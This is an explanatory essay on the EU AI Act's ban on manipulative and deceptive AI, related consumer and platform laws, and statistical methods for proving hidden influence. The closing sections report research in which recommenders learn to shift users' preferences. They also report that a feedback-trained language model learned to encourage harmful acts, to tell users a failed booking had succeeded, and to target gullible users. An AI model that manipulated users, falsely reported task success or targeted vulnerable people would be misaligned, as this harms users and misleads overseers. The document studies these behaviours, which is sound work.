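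The most likely explanation is imprecise wording. One of the Commission's examples is an image that flashes too quickly for the eye to detect *consciously*, which is an ordinary subliminal stimulus. The wording probably has little practical effect, because a company that played a truly inaudible sound would be using a listed technique, but the sound couldn't have caused anyone's decision.

The European Commission understands manipulative techniques as those that are designed to, or objectively aim to, influence people in ways that undermine their free choice. They typically exploit biases or moments of weakness. One example is background sound or imagery that makes users anxious. Under Recital 29, the ban can also cover techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. The law is therefore closer to Klenk than to Susser and colleagues on whether manipulation has to be hidden,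 and it could in principle cover the adverts for baby products that Zaire saw through and still found upsetting.

Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. The Commission's examples include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to run a scam. The Act separately requires companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI system and to label deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video). The Commission thinks such notices reduce the risk of deception but accepts that some techniques may distort people's behaviour despite them. The "Sponsored" labels failed to deter most book buyers, which suggests that the Commission is right about the limits of notices.

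### Influence that nobody intended

According to the European Commission, the word "purposefully" does not exempt the noodle company just because nobody there chose a manipulative menu. In paragraph 69 of its guidelines, the Commission says the ban also covers systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". A system may learn manipulation from training data that contains a lot of it, or from human feedback if the people rating its answers give higher marks to those that manipulate them. In both cases, the Commission considers what the system does rather than what its makers intended.

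The Commission can say that the purpose belongs to the system because the Act's definition of an AI system allows for "implicit" objectives. This reading is reasonable for the adversary that Dezfouli and colleagues trained, which timed its rewards to steer players, but less so for a bandit algorithm that counts soup sales. A court might well decide that only people have purposes, particularly as the Commission says that the bans should be "interpreted narrowly" because they carry the highest fines.

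A regulator could sometimes avoid having to show a purpose, because the Commission applies "purposefully" only to manipulative techniques, not to subliminal or deceptive ones. For instance, if a system had found its own way of hiding a price, the regulator could call that deceptive.

The Commission also exempts "merely incidental" manipulation, provided the company has taken suitable precautions against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It treats a language model's accidental falsehoods similarly. A company may escape the ban if it has warned users about such errors, built in safeguards, and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

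It is hard to say whether this exception would cover menu 14. If the menu sells more soup because it is easier to read, it isn't manipulative. If it works by placing the soup after an expensive steak, it exploits a well-known bias, and the effect is hard to call "incidental" because the software selected it for raising the score. The company doesn't know which explanation is true, but that might not protect it, since the Commission asks whether the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. The Commission also says that a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about cause, but doesn't say in whose favour.

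### When a decision is impaired

The Act bans a technique only if it "appreciably" impairs people's ability to decide, which the European Commission takes to mean a substantial reduction in that ability. This requirement is meant to separate banned techniques from ordinary influence such as effective advertising, which also leads people to buy things they wouldn't otherwise have bought.

It also sets a demanding standard for an informed decision. People need to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their behaviour. Almost no app users understand that possible effect, so on a literal reading most of them are uninformed even before a manipulative technique is used on them. The condition makes more sense as a test of how much the technique worsened their understanding.

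Authorities should usually consider the average person in the group that the system affects, a test borrowed from consumer law. If a system tailors its influence to individuals, authorities may consider particular people instead.

Looking at the average person can miss small effects in large populations. With Menu 14, 15 more users in every thousand order soup. The average user orders what she would have ordered anyway, and nobody can identify the 15 who didn't. One could say that the menu changed 15 decisions, or that it barely impaired anybody's ability to decide. The Commission requires a substantial impact, which favours the second description.

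The ban can apply before any distortion has happened. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot meant to help people exercise. If the chatbot exploits the weaknesses of certain users and pushes them to train without rest or water, and its makers have not taken suitable precautions, the ban applies even if they never wanted anyone to follow such advice. It is enough that some users could be expected to follow it and suffer a heart attack or similarly serious harm.

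### What counts as significant harm

The Act doesn't define "significant harm". The European Commission says the harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and suggests judging its significance by how severe it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Encouraging suicide or violence clearly qualifies. A companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and puts them at risk of suicidal behaviour can also qualify. Bruises and temporary discomfort usually don't, though the Commission would examine them more closely if the victims were children.

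The harm must also result from the behaviour that the system distorted. When the European Commission reviewed the bans in 2026, it concluded that Article 5(1)(a) didn't already cover AI systems that make fake sexual images of real people. Such images can do terrible harm to the person depicted, but not by manipulating her into doing anything. This is partly why the EU needed a new ban that year.

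The hardest question about hidden influence is whether many small harms can add up to a significant one. The European Commission says that the number of people affected is relevant, which is difficult to reconcile with its statement that the effects on individuals "should be always material and significant in each case".

Suppose menu 14 does make the soup look cheap, and everyone it misleads spends €2 more on dinner. With a million users a day, the company sells 15,000 extra bowls daily, which cost its customers €30,000 a day, or about €11 million a year. Yet someone who opens the app every evening buys only five or six extra bowls a year, for about €11. Recital 29 counts harms that accumulate over time, but €11 a year still isn't much. If each person's loss has to be significant, the ban doesn't cover the harm that optimizing systems most typically cause, which is a tiny loss to each of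 a very large number of people.

The Commission also doesn't treat the loss of control over one's choices as a significant harm in itself. Protecting autonomy is one of the stated reasons for the ban, but the ban doesn't cover a system that impairs people's choices without harming their health or finances. For example, the Commission says the ban doesn't prohibit a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking, because any discomfort is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it.

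For the same reason, Article 5(1)(a) would not ban Hausman and Welch's hidden "Brush your teeth!" message if an AI system delivered it. Other laws might still forbid the message, but Article 5(1)(a) does not address Hausman and Welch's complaint that it imposes somebody else's will on the viewer.

### Persuasion, advertising and consent

Besides harmless manipulation, the European Commission excludes what it calls lawful persuasion from the ban. Such persuasion gives people accurate information, is open about what the system is for, and leaves them able to weigh what they hear. It can appeal to emotion. Recommending products through a transparent algorithm that users can adjust is persuasion, while flashing imperceptible images at them is manipulation. The Commission also considers it persuasion to improve customer service with emotion-reading software that customers know about, but manipulation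 to use such software secretly to offer people higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

Complying with other laws, such as those on data protection, counts in a company's favour. Under Recital 29, common and legitimate commercial practices such as advertising are not "in themselves" harmful manipulation.

Much ordinary selling is neither persuasion in the Commission's sense nor manipulation that does significant harm. The Commission says that persuasion aligns the interests of both sides, which few advertisers could claim to do. Persuasion must also be open about its objectives, and an app that lists its most profitable dish first without telling users is not. Such selling remains legal under Article 5(1)(a) because it does too little harm to be banned, whether or not it respects the people it influences.

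Consent can keep a subliminal technique outside the ban. In paragraph 130 of the guidelines, the Commission says that an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a foreign language faster isn't manipulative if it works transparently and users make a free and informed choice to use it. According to the Act's recitals, the ban also should not affect psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation that follow the law and medical standards, which may require explicit consent, for example.

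The language example is more cautious than the smoking example, in which the Commission doesn't mention asking users for consent. The two are consistent because they concern different conditions of the ban. The learner consented, so she wasn't manipulated, while the smokers may have been manipulated but weren't significantly harmed. Still, it is odd that a company should have to be open about teaching people Spanish but not about influencing their habits without their noticing.

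Article 5(1)(a), the ban on manipulation, does not mention consent. The new ban on sexual images does, and it requires the depicted person's consent to be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit. It is therefore unclear how much legal weight ticking a box marked "personalise my experience" carries under the ban on manipulation, though the Commission's emphasis on free and informed choice suggests very little.

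### The food-ordering app

The table shows how the ban applies to the four versions of the app, assuming the company's learning system runs each one and the user is a healthy adult.

| Version | A listed technique? | An impaired decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Flashed image | Yes, subliminal | Perhaps, if it works at all | No |
| (b) Music | Perhaps, if it alters her mood | Doubtful | No |
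| (c) Menu order | Depends on why the order works | Doubtful, as the effect is small | No |
| (d) Assistant's wording | Perhaps, if it misdescribes the salad | Plausible | No |

The flashed image is the clearest case of a listed technique, and the European Commission says that a system using rapid image flashes to influence purchases "may fall under" the ban. But the ban applies only to significant harm, and someone who has soup instead of curry hasn't suffered any. The company could therefore use all four techniques without breaching Article 5(1)(a). Vicary's messages wouldn't have breached it either, because they apparently had no effect, and the only harm would have been that people bought popcorn.

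Whether the ban applies can change even when the software stays the same. Suppose a user tells the assistant that she has heart failure and that her doctor has put her on a strict low-salt diet. The assistant has learned that the word "light" sells soup, so it calls the very salty noodle soup a light choice. She orders it most evenings and ends up in hospital. The assistant gave her misleading information, she couldn't make an informed decision without knowing about the salt, and the harm was serious and easy to foresee. Nobody at the company told the assistant to mislead her, but on the Commission's reading the ban can apply without such an instruction.

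Alternatively, the company could use the whole system to sell expensive short-term loans instead of soup. A loan that someone can't repay could easily be a significant financial harm. A listing trick that was legal when selling dinner could then be illegal if it left borrowers unable to understand what they were agreeing to.

If the users were children, or people deep in debt, the company would also have to consider Article 5(1)(b), which bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. This ban also requires significant harm, but a regulator wouldn't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission does not count loneliness as such a situation, since anyone can be lonely, but says that exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

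### Objections to the ban

The ban originally targeted subliminal influence, which nobody has shown to work outside laboratories. Sceptics can therefore say that European lawmakers, like the broadcasters of the 1950s, responded to an unfounded fear. The Commission's references to "dream-hacking and brain spyware" make that criticism more plausible.

That objection had more force against the 2021 draft, which covered only subliminal techniques. The present ban also covers manipulation and deception, and the experiments with chatbots show that hidden persuasion can work quite well. Banning an ineffective technique also does little harm, because companies couldn't have profited from it. It would be more harmful if regulators spent their time looking for flashed images and failed to examine AI sales assistants.

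Cohen made nearly the opposite complaint in 2023, that the proposed ban was too narrow to deal with AI manipulation. A ban on stimuli that people can't perceive would miss messages that hide only their intent, which Cohen also counts as manipulation. The final wording addresses part of this complaint, since it covers manipulative and deceptive techniques that people can perceive, even if no person planned the manipulation. But the ban still requires significant harm, which excludes far more cases than the word "subliminal" did.

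Critics also say the ban is unclear. Article 3 of the Act defines about 70 terms, but not the three kinds of technique or significant harm. This makes it hard for a company to know in advance whether it is breaking a law under which it could be fined 7% of its turnover. The guidelines help, though a court may reject them.

Leaving the terms open makes the ban harder for an optimizing system to exploit. Such a system searches for whatever scores best within its limits, so if the law banned flashes shorter than 50 milliseconds, it might settle on 51. Judges regularly apply vague standards such as "reasonable care", but they rely on many decided cases to do so, and the ban on AI manipulation is too new to have a comparable body of them.

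The uncertainty about harm is harder to defend, because whether the ban applies depends on it. The Act gives no figure for significant financial harm, and a €300 loss that is a nuisance to one customer might make another miss the rent. The European Commission acknowledged part of the problem in its 2026 review. It said that AI-assisted scams may fall under the ban if they cause significant financial harm, and that it would watch how member states interpret that threshold.

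In the same review, the Commission looked through 3,791 reported AI incidents from January 2024 to May 2025. It picked out about 30% for closer study, and roughly two-thirds of those either fell under Article 5 or seemed close enough to consider. The short summaries in the database often left out details the Commission needed to decide whether an incident fell under Article 5. Some of those it consulted had raised concerns about dark patterns and addictive design, and the Commission judged that the existing bans cover the most harmful cases. It promised to keep monitoring those practices, along with AI companions. Most of the member states in the discussion saw no need to change the list of bans yet, mainly because nobody had enough experience of enforcing it.

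The Commission's best reply to the criticism that Article 5(1)(a) is too narrow is that it was meant only for the worst cases of manipulation, which carry the heaviest fines. The article leaves other cases to other laws, such as consumer law, which has no threshold of significant harm.

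## What do other laws forbid, and can hidden influence be proved?

Several EU laws forbid some kinds of hidden influence even when it does no significant harm. The clearest ban is in the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which governs television and on-demand video. Article 9 requires member states to ensure that commercial communications "shall not use subliminal techniques". The 2010 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's online law library, attaches no conditions to this ban. An authority has to show that an advertisement used such a technique, but not that the technique worked or hurt anybody. Vicary's popcorn messages would break this rule on European television today, even though they apparently had no effect on popcorn sales.

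The directive's 2018 revision kept the ban, and the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Audiovisual commercial communications* also lists advertising rules specific to video-sharing platforms. According to *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025), the European Commission sees the AI Act's ban as supporting the older one. But Article 9 covers only commercial messages, so a health ministry could probably still flash "Brush your teeth!" without breaching it. An app for ordering dinner is probably not an audiovisual media service, so the flashed picture of soup wouldn't breach it either.

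Article 9 also bans surreptitious advertising, in which a programme shows a product in order to promote it and may mislead viewers about why it is there. Viewers see the product, but the aim is hidden. Because aims are hard to prove, the directive treats the promotion as intentional if somebody paid for the product to appear. An investigator can then rely on evidence of payment, such as an invoice, instead of working out what the producer was thinking.

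### Shops and platforms

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is much broader and covers nearly everything traders do to sell to consumers, online or in a shop. Under its general rule, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional standards and materially distorts the average consumer's economic behaviour, or is likely to. A practice distorts behaviour if it leads consumers to make a commercial decision they would not otherwise have made. The directive also forbids misleading and aggressive practices, and lists practices that are always unfair. Hiding a commercial aim can count as misleading if the aim isn't obvious from the context.

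Buying a bowl of soup is a commercial decision, so the law can apply even when very little money is at stake. The noodle company's assistant could break the law if it passed off a sales pitch as impartial advice. Menu 14 is a harder case because this test, too, is based on the average consumer, whose order the menu doesn't change.

The directive has not stopped dark patterns from spreading. A 2022 study for the European Commission found at least one on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, thinks the law often forbids these designs already, but that making regulators prove unfairness through complex legal assessments has worked poorly. (Domínguez de Olazábal advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, which has lobbied for stricter rules.)

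The Digital Services Act, a later law on online services, appears to fill the gap. Its Article 25 forbids online platforms to design or run their interfaces in a way that "deceives or manipulates" users, or otherwise materially impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Recital 67 says the impairment can be "either on purpose or in effect", which would cover software that learns to manipulate users without anyone intending it. The recital also says that platforms should be prohibited from "nudging" users. Read literally, that would prohibit many harmless reminders, but Article 25 itself doesn't mention nudging.

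However, Article 25 has two large gaps. It applies only to online platforms, which carry material from other people, such as social networks and marketplaces, so it doesn't cover a company that sells its own noodles through its own app. Its second paragraph, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, also excludes any practice that the 2005 directive or the EU's data protection law covers. The directive covers most selling to consumers, so even a marketplace that steered diners towards soup could argue that Article 25 did not apply.

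### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which would close much of this gap. It would replace the 2005 directive and its 27 national versions with a single regulation that keeps the directive's substance and applies directly in every member state. It would also add rules on dark patterns, addictive design and personalisation. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, still have to negotiate the text and may change it a good deal.

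According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the general ban in Article 10 would forbid traders to run online interfaces "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or is otherwise likely to materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording resembles Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, but the ban would apply to every trader with an online interface, including the noodle company.

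The proposal also blacklists ten deceptive designs. Stanciuc (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, mentions false claims that stock is running low, pre-ticked extras, and nagging pop-ups. Domínguez de Olazábal also mentions fake notifications and deliberately complicated refusal procedures. The Commission could add to the list through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without a new law.

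Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and want it to cover the whole blacklist, including its offline practices. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the power is likely to prompt a legal argument, because the EU's treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature and a new outright ban might count as an essential element.

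A blacklist makes violations much easier to prove. If a shop shows "only 2 left" and has 400 in the warehouse, the regulator can prove it with a screenshot and the stock figures, without measuring how the message affected customers. But a blacklist can only include tricks that someone already knows about, so a regulator would have to use the general ban against menu 14.

The table sets the proposal beside the existing rules.

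| Rule | Whom it covers | What an authority must show | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audiovisual directive, Article 9 | Television and video advertising | A subliminal technique | Not needed |
| 2005 directive, general rule | Traders selling to consumers | Unprofessional conduct likely to distort the average consumer's decisions | Not needed |
| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | Online platforms, with the exclusions above | An interface that deceives, manipulates or otherwise impairs free choice | Not needed |
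| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | Traders with an online interface | An interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or to distort their behaviour | Not needed |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Suppliers and users of AI systems | A listed kind of technique that distorts behaviour by impairing a decision | Needed |

Under Article 10, a trick that cost diners €11 a year each could be illegal if it was likely to manipulate them. A regulator also wouldn't have to argue about whether a bandit algorithm is an AI system or can do anything "purposefully". But unlike the AI Act, the proposal covers only commercial practices, so a campaign that secretly used a chatbot to turn voters against a basic income would fall outside it unless a trader was selling something.

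The penalties would be large, though smaller than the AI Act's. The Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements. In cross-border cases, national authorities would need the power to impose fines of at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned.

### What the proposal leaves out

The Commission's impact assessment favoured a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out, the proposal doesn't contain one. Article 12 bans advertising based on profiling when the trader is reasonably certain that the consumer is a minor, or when the profiling uses specially protected data, such as data about health, religion or sexual orientation.

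That protected list omits many weaknesses an advertiser would like to know about. Article 12 wouldn't stop a lender from aiming adverts at people who seem to be running out of money, or a retailer from matching its slogans to a shopper's predicted extroversion. These adverts might still break the general rule against unfair practices, but an authority would have to make that case each time.

The proposal widens the general test for who counts as vulnerable. The 2005 directive refers to infirmity, age and credulity, and the new text adds any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues approve, because it recognises that vulnerability can come from someone's situation. Domínguez de Olazábal is less satisfied, and argues that exhaustion, loneliness or money worries can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. The word "gravity"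 looks like a problem, because a learning system can profit from people who are only slightly tired late at night, and few judges would consider that serious enough to meet the test.

For features that encourage compulsive use, such as autoplay and endless scrolling, Article 17 mostly requires an off switch. The Commission considered having these features off by default and rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Among people who supported EU action on addictive design in its consultation, 58% preferred to opt in. An off switch is a weak remedy for hidden influence in particular, since a user who hasn't noticed anything has no reason to look for the switch. (A separate article would at least stop companies from designing their way around these rules, for instance by burying the switch.)

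It is also unclear how the proposal would fit with the Digital Services Act. In Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues' *Digitalregeln* (2026), the law professor Christoph Busch says his first impression is that the new rules fit well into existing law. The briefing also reports that the Digital Services Act takes precedence where it overlaps with the proposal. But the 2005 directive takes precedence over Article 25 of that Act, and the Commission wants references to the directive to be read as references to its replacement. Read literally, each law could leave a platform's manipulative menu for the other to regulate. A court would presumably resolve this, but it would be better if the legislators did so first.

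### Who would complain?

Consumer authorities depend heavily on complaints. Someone who can't cancel a subscription knows it and may write to a regulator. But the users who bought soup because of menu 14 enjoyed their dinner and don't know the menu influenced them, so they have no reason to complain.

Even if one of them suspected something, she couldn't prove it from her own orders. Of every 1,000 people who see menu 14, 115 buy the soup, and 100 of them would have bought it from an ordinary menu. Assuming the menu put nobody off soup, it changed the orders of the other 15, so the chance that it changed any particular buyer's order is 15 in 115, or about 13%. If each of the 115 went to a court that asked whether the menu had more likely than not changed her order, all of them would lose, including the 15 whose orders it did change.

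Rules that apply to practices *likely* to distort behaviour avoid this difficulty, because an authority can show an effect on a population without naming a victim. To do that, it has to compare people who saw the menu with similar people who didn't.

### How many users it takes

Suppose an authority wants to know whether menu 14 raises soup purchases from 10% to 11.5%. It assigns users at random to menu 14 or an ordinary menu and compares the two purchase rates. The usual formula for the number of users needed in each group is

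n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.10 and p₂ is 0.115. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% if the menus are really equal, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Filling in the numbers gives

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0900 + 0.1018) / 0.000225 ≈ 6,700

So the authority needs about 13,400 users in total. The company needed more users per menu because it was trying to find the best of twenty. An app with a million users a day could supply the authority's 13,400 in about 20 minutes. A consumer group that persuaded 1,000 users to take part, 500 for each menu, would have about a one-in-eight chance of detecting the effect. A single user who ordered every evening from one of the two menus, chosen at random, would need about 37 years to produce as much data as the authority needs.

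Smaller effects are much harder to detect, because halving the difference between the rates roughly quadruples the number of users needed. If the menu added 0.15 points instead of 1.5, the authority would need about 630,000 users in each group. The company could still detect that effect within days, and at a million users a day the menu would add 1,500 bowls of soup daily.

Test accounts can't replace such an experiment. They can show that menus differ between users, but not that the menus change what people order, because nobody using a test account is deciding what to eat.

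### What the company's records would show

The company has usually run the experiment already, and its logs record which menu each user saw and what she bought. An authority that can demand those logs may not need to run its own experiment. Under the proposed reforms, the Commission would gain the power to investigate widespread infringements itself.

Logs from a bandit algorithm need careful handling, because the software changes how often it shows each menu as it learns. Suppose two menus are equally good. On Monday, the software shows each menu to 5,000 people, and 10% of each group buy soup. Menu 14 has a lucky start, so on Friday the software shows it to 9,000 people and the other menu to 1,000. Friday is cold, and 20% of each group buy soup. Over the two days, 16.4% of the people shown menu 14 buy soup (2,300 of 14,000), compared with 11.7% for the other menu (700 of 6,000). The rates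 differ only because the software showed menu 14 more often on the cold day, when people were more likely to buy soup from either menu.

An investigator can avoid this mistake by comparing the menus within each day. With more complicated systems, she would need to know how likely the software was to show each menu to each user at that moment, and give more weight to the unlikely cases. A company that kept only its total sales would have discarded this evidence, perhaps without intending to hide anything.

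A permanent comparison group would be simpler. The company could give a random 1% of its users an alphabetical list. With a million users a day, that would be 10,000 people. Because the other group is so large, a little over 3,000 people in the small one would be enough to detect a 1.5-point shift. The company would sell about 150 fewer bowls of soup a day. Running the comparison for weeks would guard against a single unusual day.

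None of this shows that the influence was manipulative, since an alphabetical list might just be a bad menu. To find out, an investigator would have to change one feature at a time. If the extra sales disappear when she moves the expensive steak away from the soup, the menu probably worked by making the soup look cheap. If they disappear when she makes every menu equally legible, the company has a good defence. If both matter, a court would have to decide how much trickery to allow.

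### Proving that people were unaware, and what the company wanted

Some laws can be applied without proving that people were unaware of an influence. Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act doesn't require an influence to be hidden, and an investigator can check for a breach of the television ban by going through the advertisement frame by frame. But whether users knew what the company was doing would help to show whether the company deceived them, and could determine whether a technique counts as subliminal under the AI Act.

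An investigator could test users' awareness straight after they order, before they forget. She could show each user two menus, an ordinary one and the one the software chose in order to sell soup, and ask which was which. If users can't tell, about half will guess correctly. With 1,000 users, the result would be accurate to within about three percentage points. A test on 50 people could easily miss some real awareness, which is the mistake Shanks found in many psychology experiments.

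This would show only that users can't spot the arrangement. Some might still know in general that the app puts profitable dishes first, so the investigator should also ask why users think the soup was at the top. If most say it was there because it is popular, but the company ranked it by profit, she has evidence that they held a false belief that benefited the company.

The company's aim is often easier to establish than the users' state of mind, because somebody had to write it down. A learning system has a score defined in its code, and a chatbot has instructions. If a real bookshop's files contained an instruction to hide persuasion, like the one in the book experiment, a regulator would have little need to survey the customers. In milder cases, a stated objective such as "Maximise earnings per visit" makes it hard to claim that the menu existed to help people find dinner, though it doesn't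 prove manipulation.

A company could respond by writing down less, or by giving its system a harmless-sounding goal such as "user satisfaction" that in practice tracks sales. So an authority should compare the stated objective with what the system actually rewarded. Emails about test results may be better evidence than either, particularly if they show that an employee asked why menu 14 was doing so well and a manager told her not to look into it.

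### The enforcement record

The best-known EU case on manipulative design so far concerned a visible feature, the blue tick on X (formerly Twitter). In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. One of the breaches was the tick's deceptive design. Users took it as a sign that X had verified an account, but anyone could pay for it. The Commission could compare the tick's apparent meaning with what X actually checked, so it did not need to measure a change in users' behaviour.

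The case against TikTok comes closer to influence that people don't notice. *TikTok under the DSA* (2026) describes the Commission's preliminary findings from that February, which concern how the platform's design shapes users' behaviour and engagement. The investigation is not finished, and TikTok can contest the findings. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks created by their design. This helps regulators, because a platform may be in breach simply for never having examined how its design affects people. The noodle company has no such duty under the Act, so the Act doesn't require it to find out why menu 14 works.

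The rules for enforcing Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act began to apply only in August 2026. An authority that started on the first day would have had four months to obtain a company's logs, establish how its system worked, show that it was likely to cause significant harm, and hear the company's reply. The Commission took almost two years to fine X after opening its case, even though the blue tick was publicly visible throughout.

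## When is imperceptible influence a sign of misalignment?

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what the people it serves or answers to want, or would endorse. An authority could therefore prove that the food-ordering app's menu 14 tricks diners without showing that the software is misaligned, because the company built it to sell more soup and it does. The app serves its users but answers to the company, so the verdict can depend on whose wishes count.

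### Three ways a system can end up steering people

In the simplest case, the operator orders the influence. The noodle company instructs its assistant to promote the soup and to hide that it is doing so, and the assistant obeys. An engineer who defines alignment as doing what the operator intends would call the assistant aligned and blame the company. A user would say that it worked against her while posing as her adviser. They agree about the facts, so it is clearer to call the assistant aligned with the company and misaligned with the user. Making it better at following instructions would only make things worse for her. If the company rents the underlying model from an AI developer that forbids such uses, the assistant is also misaligned with the developer.

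Learned influence needs no order. The software settles on something misleading because it raises the score, as may have happened with menu 14. Users who found out that the soup only looked cheap would call the system misaligned with them. The company's view depends on why it chose the score. If managers wanted contented customers and used sales as a stand-in, the software has given them something they didn't want. If they wanted sales and didn't care how they came about, they can't complain of a malfunction. (On the European Commission's reading, the AI Act's ban can cover manipulation that no human intended.)

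Covert help is the hardest to classify. Suppose software infers from a user's searches that she would like to eat less salt, and moves the saltiest dishes down her menu without telling her. She would like the result if she knew. Anyone who judges a system by whether people get what they want would call this system aligned. Hausman and Welch, who objected to hidden messages about brushing teeth, would reply that the hidden change substitutes someone else's will for hers.

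Whether the system is misaligned depends largely on what she would endorse. If she likes the dinners but would resent the secrecy, the system isn't doing what she would endorse, because her wishes cover the method as well as the result. If she would be happy with both, "misaligned" seems the wrong word, though she could still say that somebody should have asked her.

### When changing the customer pays

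Learned influence can appear in a system whose builders meant no harm, and the reason is easiest to see in a formula. Builders usually train a system as if what people want stayed fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, dropped that assumption. They write θ for a person's state of mind, meaning everything that affects how she rates what the system does, including her tastes, beliefs and moods. If she rates each action as the person she is at that moment, the system learns to maximise

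U = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ)

Here s is the situation, a is the system's action, R is her rating, and the sum runs over all the steps the system plans for. A problem arises if an action today can change her state of mind, θₜ, because the system can then raise its total by changing how she gives later ratings.

Suppose a user orders dinner on the food-ordering app on two evenings and rates each dinner out of ten. At first she likes light food, and rates a salad 6 and the soup 4. But one bowl of soup gives her a taste for salt, and she then rates the soup 9 and a salad 2.

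| Plan | First evening | Second evening | Total, as she rates it at the time | Total by her original tastes | Total by the tastes she ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad twice | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Soup twice | 4 | 9 | 13 | 8 | 18 |

A system that plans for both evenings recommends the soup, giving up two points on the first evening to gain three on the second. It can do this without any concept of taste, using only records showing that people who start with soup give higher ratings later. Both dinners were poor by the standards she arrived with but excellent by the standards she leaves with.

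In this example, a system that planned for one evening at a time would recommend the salad. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar case in which a recommender can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates his first exposure to conspiracy theories at −100 and each later one at +100, so changing him produces a higher total rating once the system plans at least three steps ahead. They also prove a more general result for people who have two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after changing. If the changed person gives higher average ratings than the unchanged one ever would, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make the change.

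Keeping systems short-sighted doesn't remove every bad incentive. Clickbait gets a click today but reduces trust later, so a short-sighted recommender promotes it, while a far-sighted one may not. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

Keeping a system short-sighted is also surprisingly hard. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) consider a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its audience easier to predict. In a news recommender, they would count changing the audience as a form of cheating, which arises because the designers specified the goal but not how to reach it. They call an incentive hidden when a learner behaves as if it weren't there.

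Researchers built a small game to see what brings out a hidden incentive. In each round, a learner could make an investment that lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its next reward by a whole point. The researchers set the learners to care only about the present round, so they should have refused to invest, and ordinary learners nearly always did refuse. The researchers then trained learners in groups and regularly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Many groups now invested, although the scoring was the same, because selection favoured learners that happened to have invested earlier. Learners trained with Q-learning, another common method, also kept investing in three of five runs without such selection.

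Krueger and colleagues found a similar pattern in a toy news recommender. Selection made its predictions more accurate and also changed users' interests faster and further. They had built the possibility of such changes into the simulation, so the result is not evidence of how much real news feeds change people. But it shows that a seemingly harmless change in the training method can reveal an incentive that was already in the score.

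Something like this could happen at the noodle company. Software that scores each visit separately isn't rewarded for making customers want more noodles in the future. But if the company runs several versions of the software and keeps whichever has earned the most after three months, it has added a round of selection by hand, and may end up with the version that makes people fonder of noodles.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured the trade-off in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, again with simulated users. They trained one recommender to maximise long-run engagement and another to maximise immediate engagement. The long-run recommender got more engagement, 7.49 against 5.71. But when the researchers scored the same recommendations by the tastes users had at the start, it scored −0.08 and the short-run recommender scored 1.99. The long-run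 recommender had increased engagement with content that would not have appealed to its users at the start.

A third version was penalized for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. Its score by the original tastes rose to 6.21, and engagement fell to 5.28, almost 30% below the far-sighted version. Carroll and colleagues call this loss of engagement slight, though few companies would agree. They also chose a simulation that would reveal the incentive, by making users with certain tastes more predictable, and they say that not every real platform will have that property.

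### Training on approval

In those simulations, a recommender chose items from a list. A language model can also choose its words, and Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that it may learn to use them to manipulate users. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, without telling it to manipulate anyone.

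Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When users wanted support for taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded the model for giving it, it learned to encourage them. In another task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users rated it poorly when it reported the failure, so it learned to tell them the booking had gone through.

The most worrying result came from the therapy conversations, where the researchers reduced the share of users who rewarded harmful encouragement to 2%. The model learned to recognise these users and encourage them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. In the main version of the experiment, the background notes on the susceptible users hinted that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted without these hints.

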